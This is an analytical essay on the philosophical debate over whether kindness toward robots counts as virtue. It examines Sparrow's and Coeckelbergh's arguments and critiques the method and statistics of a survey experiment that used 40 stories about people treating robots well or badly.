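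Cappuccio and other colleagues later developed this idea into "virtuous robotics", which treats our dealings with robots as a chance to become better people. Open Forum's *Negotiating the morality of human-robot relations* gives the example of a child-sized robot it calls Kasper, made for children with autism and learning difficulties. The robot says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when touched gently. Its designers defined good treatment quite exactly, but they based the definition on how people like to be touched. The child may learn something useful about other children, but not about what is good for the robot.

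There is little evidence that robots make people more virtuous. Eduardo Sandoval, one of Cappuccio's co-authors, thinks social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human interaction. As support for ranking them above phone apps, Open Forum mentions only that he tried some exercise and meditation apps himself.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies to Sparrow that a person could practice kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later, just as pilots practice in a simulator before they fly. If the person knows this is practice, they aren't deluded about the robot. They have a sensible goal and a method for reaching it, which sounds like practical wisdom.

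Sparrow could accept this, since he doesn't deny that practice might work. Coeckelbergh goes further and suggests that the kindness may already be real, because the pilot in the simulator is really training. But training to fly isn't flying. Hours in a simulator can make someone a better pilot, and we may admire their diligence, but they haven't transported any passengers by doing it.

To be good practice for treating animals or people well, a robot would need to respond to mistakes as they do. A flight simulator works because engineers know how an aircraft responds to a pilot's mistakes and build in the same responses. A robot dog that wagged its tail at everything would be more like a simulator that never crashed. The robot's owner might learn that all attention is welcome, which is a bad lesson for anyone who later lives with a real dog or another person.

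### Does Sparrow use a double standard?

Another of Coeckelbergh's objections is that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, they ought to praise kindness more. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a norm from people's habits. But Sparrow also gives reasons for being more suspicious of virtue, such as the greater danger of overlooking vice, and Coeckelbergh would have to answer those.

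Coeckelbergh also argues that ignorance should be a barrier to vice as well as to virtue, because someone who does wrong deliberately has to know how to do it and why it is wrong. This is partly right. The man with the bat has to know what a yelp means to enjoy causing it. But kindness to a dog requires knowing what makes its life go well, and he can be cruel without knowing that.

Another objection is that Sparrow doesn't specify which false beliefs spoil a kindness. Coeckelbergh imagines someone who knows that a robot is a machine but thinks it is intelligent, when a person is controlling it remotely. If any false belief spoiled a kindness, almost nobody could be kind to an animal, since most of us are wrong about animals in some way. Sparrow's best answer would be that only some beliefs matter, above all the belief that the recipient can benefit.

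The most serious objection is that Sparrow treats cruelty and kindness inconsistently. Virtue ethics was attractive because it let us condemn cruelty to a robot without settling anything about the robot. But his account of kindness depends on the robot's properties, because kindness to something that can't benefit isn't real kindness. Coeckelbergh thinks this undermines the reason for using virtue ethics.

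Sparrow could reply that he is still judging the person in both cases, because failing to notice that a robot can't benefit is a fault in the person. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that we have to assume a robot has no mind before we can deny someone credit for being kind to it, whereas we can condemn cruelty without knowing whether the robot has one.

Coeckelbergh asks who gets to make that assumption. He points out that white men have long denied the needs of women, nonwhite people, children and animals, and that robot companies have their own reasons for selling machines as "companions". That history is a good reason to be careful about declaring that a robot needs nothing, but it isn't evidence that a robot dog needs petting.

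### Forty stories about robots

*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* presents the first experiment designed to test whether people share Sparrow's reactions. Christoph Bartneck, one of the researchers, had earlier compared the abuse of a human with the abuse of a robot. The team took Sparrow to predict that people condemn bad acts toward robots more strongly than they praise good acts of similar moral weight.

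We can picture this prediction as a graph, with the permissibility of an act along the bottom and the apparent virtue of the person up the side. Sparrow's view would give a concave curve, which is steep among the bad acts and flattens out among the good ones. With invented numbers, an act three points worse than neutral might cost a person four points of virtue, while an act three points better than neutral earned them only one. A straight line would mean that praise and blame were equal, and a convex curve that people were more generous with praise. (This is a mild version of Sparrow's view. If kindness to a robot earned no praise at all, the line would be completely flat above neutral.)

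A concave curve could also come from negativity bias, people's tendency to respond more strongly to bad events than to good ones. To tell whether the curve reflected this bias or something specific to robots, researchers would need to test the same acts toward humans. If blame outweighed praise by the same amount for both, negativity bias could explain the result without appeal to practical wisdom. The experiment included only robots, so a concave curve would have been hard to interpret.

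The researchers needed 40 stories, one for each of ten levels of permissibility within each of four virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. They found large collections of stories about how people treat each other, but these "often make no sense when a robot is inserted". They adapted 19 and wrote the other 21. They drafted three versions of each story, had people rate how permissible the behavior was, and wrote new stories to fill the gaps, especially at the extremes. Then they repeated the process.

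The definitions of virtue toward robots are much vaguer than the stories and would not help an owner decide what to do from day to day. Prudence means reacting "sensibly and appropriately" to a robot, justice involves "appropriate relationships" with robots, and courage is a willingness to act "appropriately" toward them.

In a justice story at level 2, Grace deliberately trips a robot cleaning a hallway and laughs when it falls. At level 8, Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet. In the courage story at level 10, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken-off arm because the manufacturer no longer makes that part.

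The final sample was 146 adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level, so about 15 people judged each level. Participants read the four stories for their level and rated 24 statements about the main character of each story, such as "Sam takes responsibility for the consequences of his actions". They then rated how permissible the behavior was, how right or wrong it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved. All the scales ran from 1 to 10.

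### How symmetrical were the judgments?

The researchers fitted seven kinds of curve to the ratings, and a cubic curve fitted best for all four virtues. It accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. The researchers classified cubic curves as symmetrical and concluded that participants praised kind behavior as much as they condemned cruel behavior. Scimex's *Being kind to a robot makes you a good person* also reports that over 140 people had balanced responses to helping and harming robots.

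The type of curve can't establish this. Every cubic curve is symmetrical around some point, but praise and blame are equal only if that point is where people's judgments are neutral. The researchers also classify quadratic curves as symmetrical, although a quadratic can be exactly the concave curve they attribute to Sparrow. An example is:

virtue = 10 − (10 − permissibility)² ÷ 9

On this curve, the worst act (permissibility 1) gets a virtue rating of 1 and the best gets 10. An act in the middle of the permissibility scale (5.5) gets 7.75. The worst act therefore rates 6.75 points below the middle one, while the best rates only 2.25 points above it.

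The paper's figures provide better evidence against a concave curve. If the ratings curved as Sparrow's view predicts, a quadratic should fit them clearly better than a straight line. For courage, the straight line accounted for 48.9% of the variation and the quadratic for 49.2%, and the gains for the other virtues were about as small.

Averaging the paper's virtue ratings for each level gives a simpler picture:

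| Level of the story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average virtue rating | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

The worst and best stories were rated about equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5.5, at roughly 2.4 points each. But ratings stop rising after level 7, so the most heroic behavior was rated no higher than the behavior in level 7 stories, one of which has Eric vote against his own robot because another performed better. The researchers suggest that people may sort others into good and bad instead of judging by degrees. The jump in ratings between levels 5 and 7 fits this explanation.

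The symmetry also depends on 5.5 being the neutral point, and it may not be. Readers might give a stranger the benefit of the doubt and start from a rating of 6.5. The worst stories would then lower a person's rating by 3.4 points and the best would raise it by 1.4, which is the kind of asymmetry Sparrow describes. The researchers could have checked this by asking for ratings of people who had not yet done anything to a robot.

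Low ratings also probably do not measure blame. One of the statements was that Sam sets challenging goals. Someone who strongly disagrees thinks that Sam lacks a good quality, not that he is cruel. But participants seem to have ignored such distinctions and rated everyone on a single scale from good to bad, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Which kindnesses the stories tested

Sparrow's main example of kindness is petting a robot dog, and none of the 40 stories is about that. Of the 12 stories at the top three levels, eight are about repairing, protecting or rescuing robots, or finding better ways to do so. In another, Eva shares the credit for an artwork with a robot. The other three don't benefit a robot. Jane beats robots in a medical competition, Ryan limits his time with his robot to avoid depending on it too much, and Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a robot cashier malfunctions.

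The experiment therefore mostly tested the kindnesses that are easiest to specify, where a robot has a known fault or faces a known danger. In none of the stories does someone give a robot a day off. Many of the good acts also help people, who get safer workplaces and longer-lasting machines, so participants could praise them without caring about robots. Participants could likewise condemn some of the bad acts for other reasons, because in some stories a worker gets injured, and in another Eva lies to a company robot about her hours to get extra pay.

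Participants may also have imagined robots that can feel. In the stories, robots thank the people who help them, and one cries when a man rapes it. Scimex mentions as a limitation that participants saw no specific robot and may have pictured different machines. Anyone who pictured a robot that can feel could praise its rescuer without disagreeing with Sparrow, whose argument is about robots that feel nothing.

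The researchers also question one of their own examples. They note that rescuing a child from a burning building is courageous, but risking your life for an inanimate object may be reckless. Zoe does something close to this for a robot's arm in the story meant to show the most courage. If she is reckless, she belongs much lower on the scale.

Even with these problems, the result counts against Sparrow's impression that his reactions are common, at least for repair and rescue. It doesn't show whether people should praise such acts. Sparrow could say that the participants gave too much praise, just as Coeckelbergh could have said they gave too little if the result had gone the other way. Nor does it show whether good treatment is harder to specify than bad treatment, because participants judged acts that the researchers had already described.

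### Matching a kindness with a cruelty

We can test whether people blame more than they praise only by comparing acts of equal moral weight. If people condemn setting fire to a robot more strongly than they praise saying "excuse me" to one, the difference may only reflect how much more serious the first act is. The researchers matched their stories by how permissible people found them, but permissibility is a poor measure of how good an act is. Sharing an umbrella with a robot is better than walking past it, but both are completely permissible.

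Another problem with the final graph is that one of the three questions behind its permissibility score was how much blame or praise the behavior deserved. People who were reluctant to praise kindness to robots could therefore have lowered a kind act's score on both axes, which would partly hide the asymmetry. The three questions also did not consistently measure the same thing. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency, was 0.288, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

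The stories suggest that the matching may have hidden an asymmetry. Grace's trick on the cleaning robot, at level 2, took a second. The corresponding level on the good side is 9, where Eric finds the best repair service for his robot and organizes workshops on robot care, and Sam takes on a larger man with a knife to protect a robot. If we measured moral weight by effort or risk, people would seem to demand far more of a kind person than of a cruel one before judging the two equally strongly.

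Researchers could instead match good and bad acts by how much they affect the robot. This works for damage and repair, because a repair can undo the damage. For example, they could compare someone who cracks a delivery robot's casing with a stranger who pays to have the same crack fixed. But to match a kick with an equally beneficial day off, they would have to know how much good a day off does a robot.
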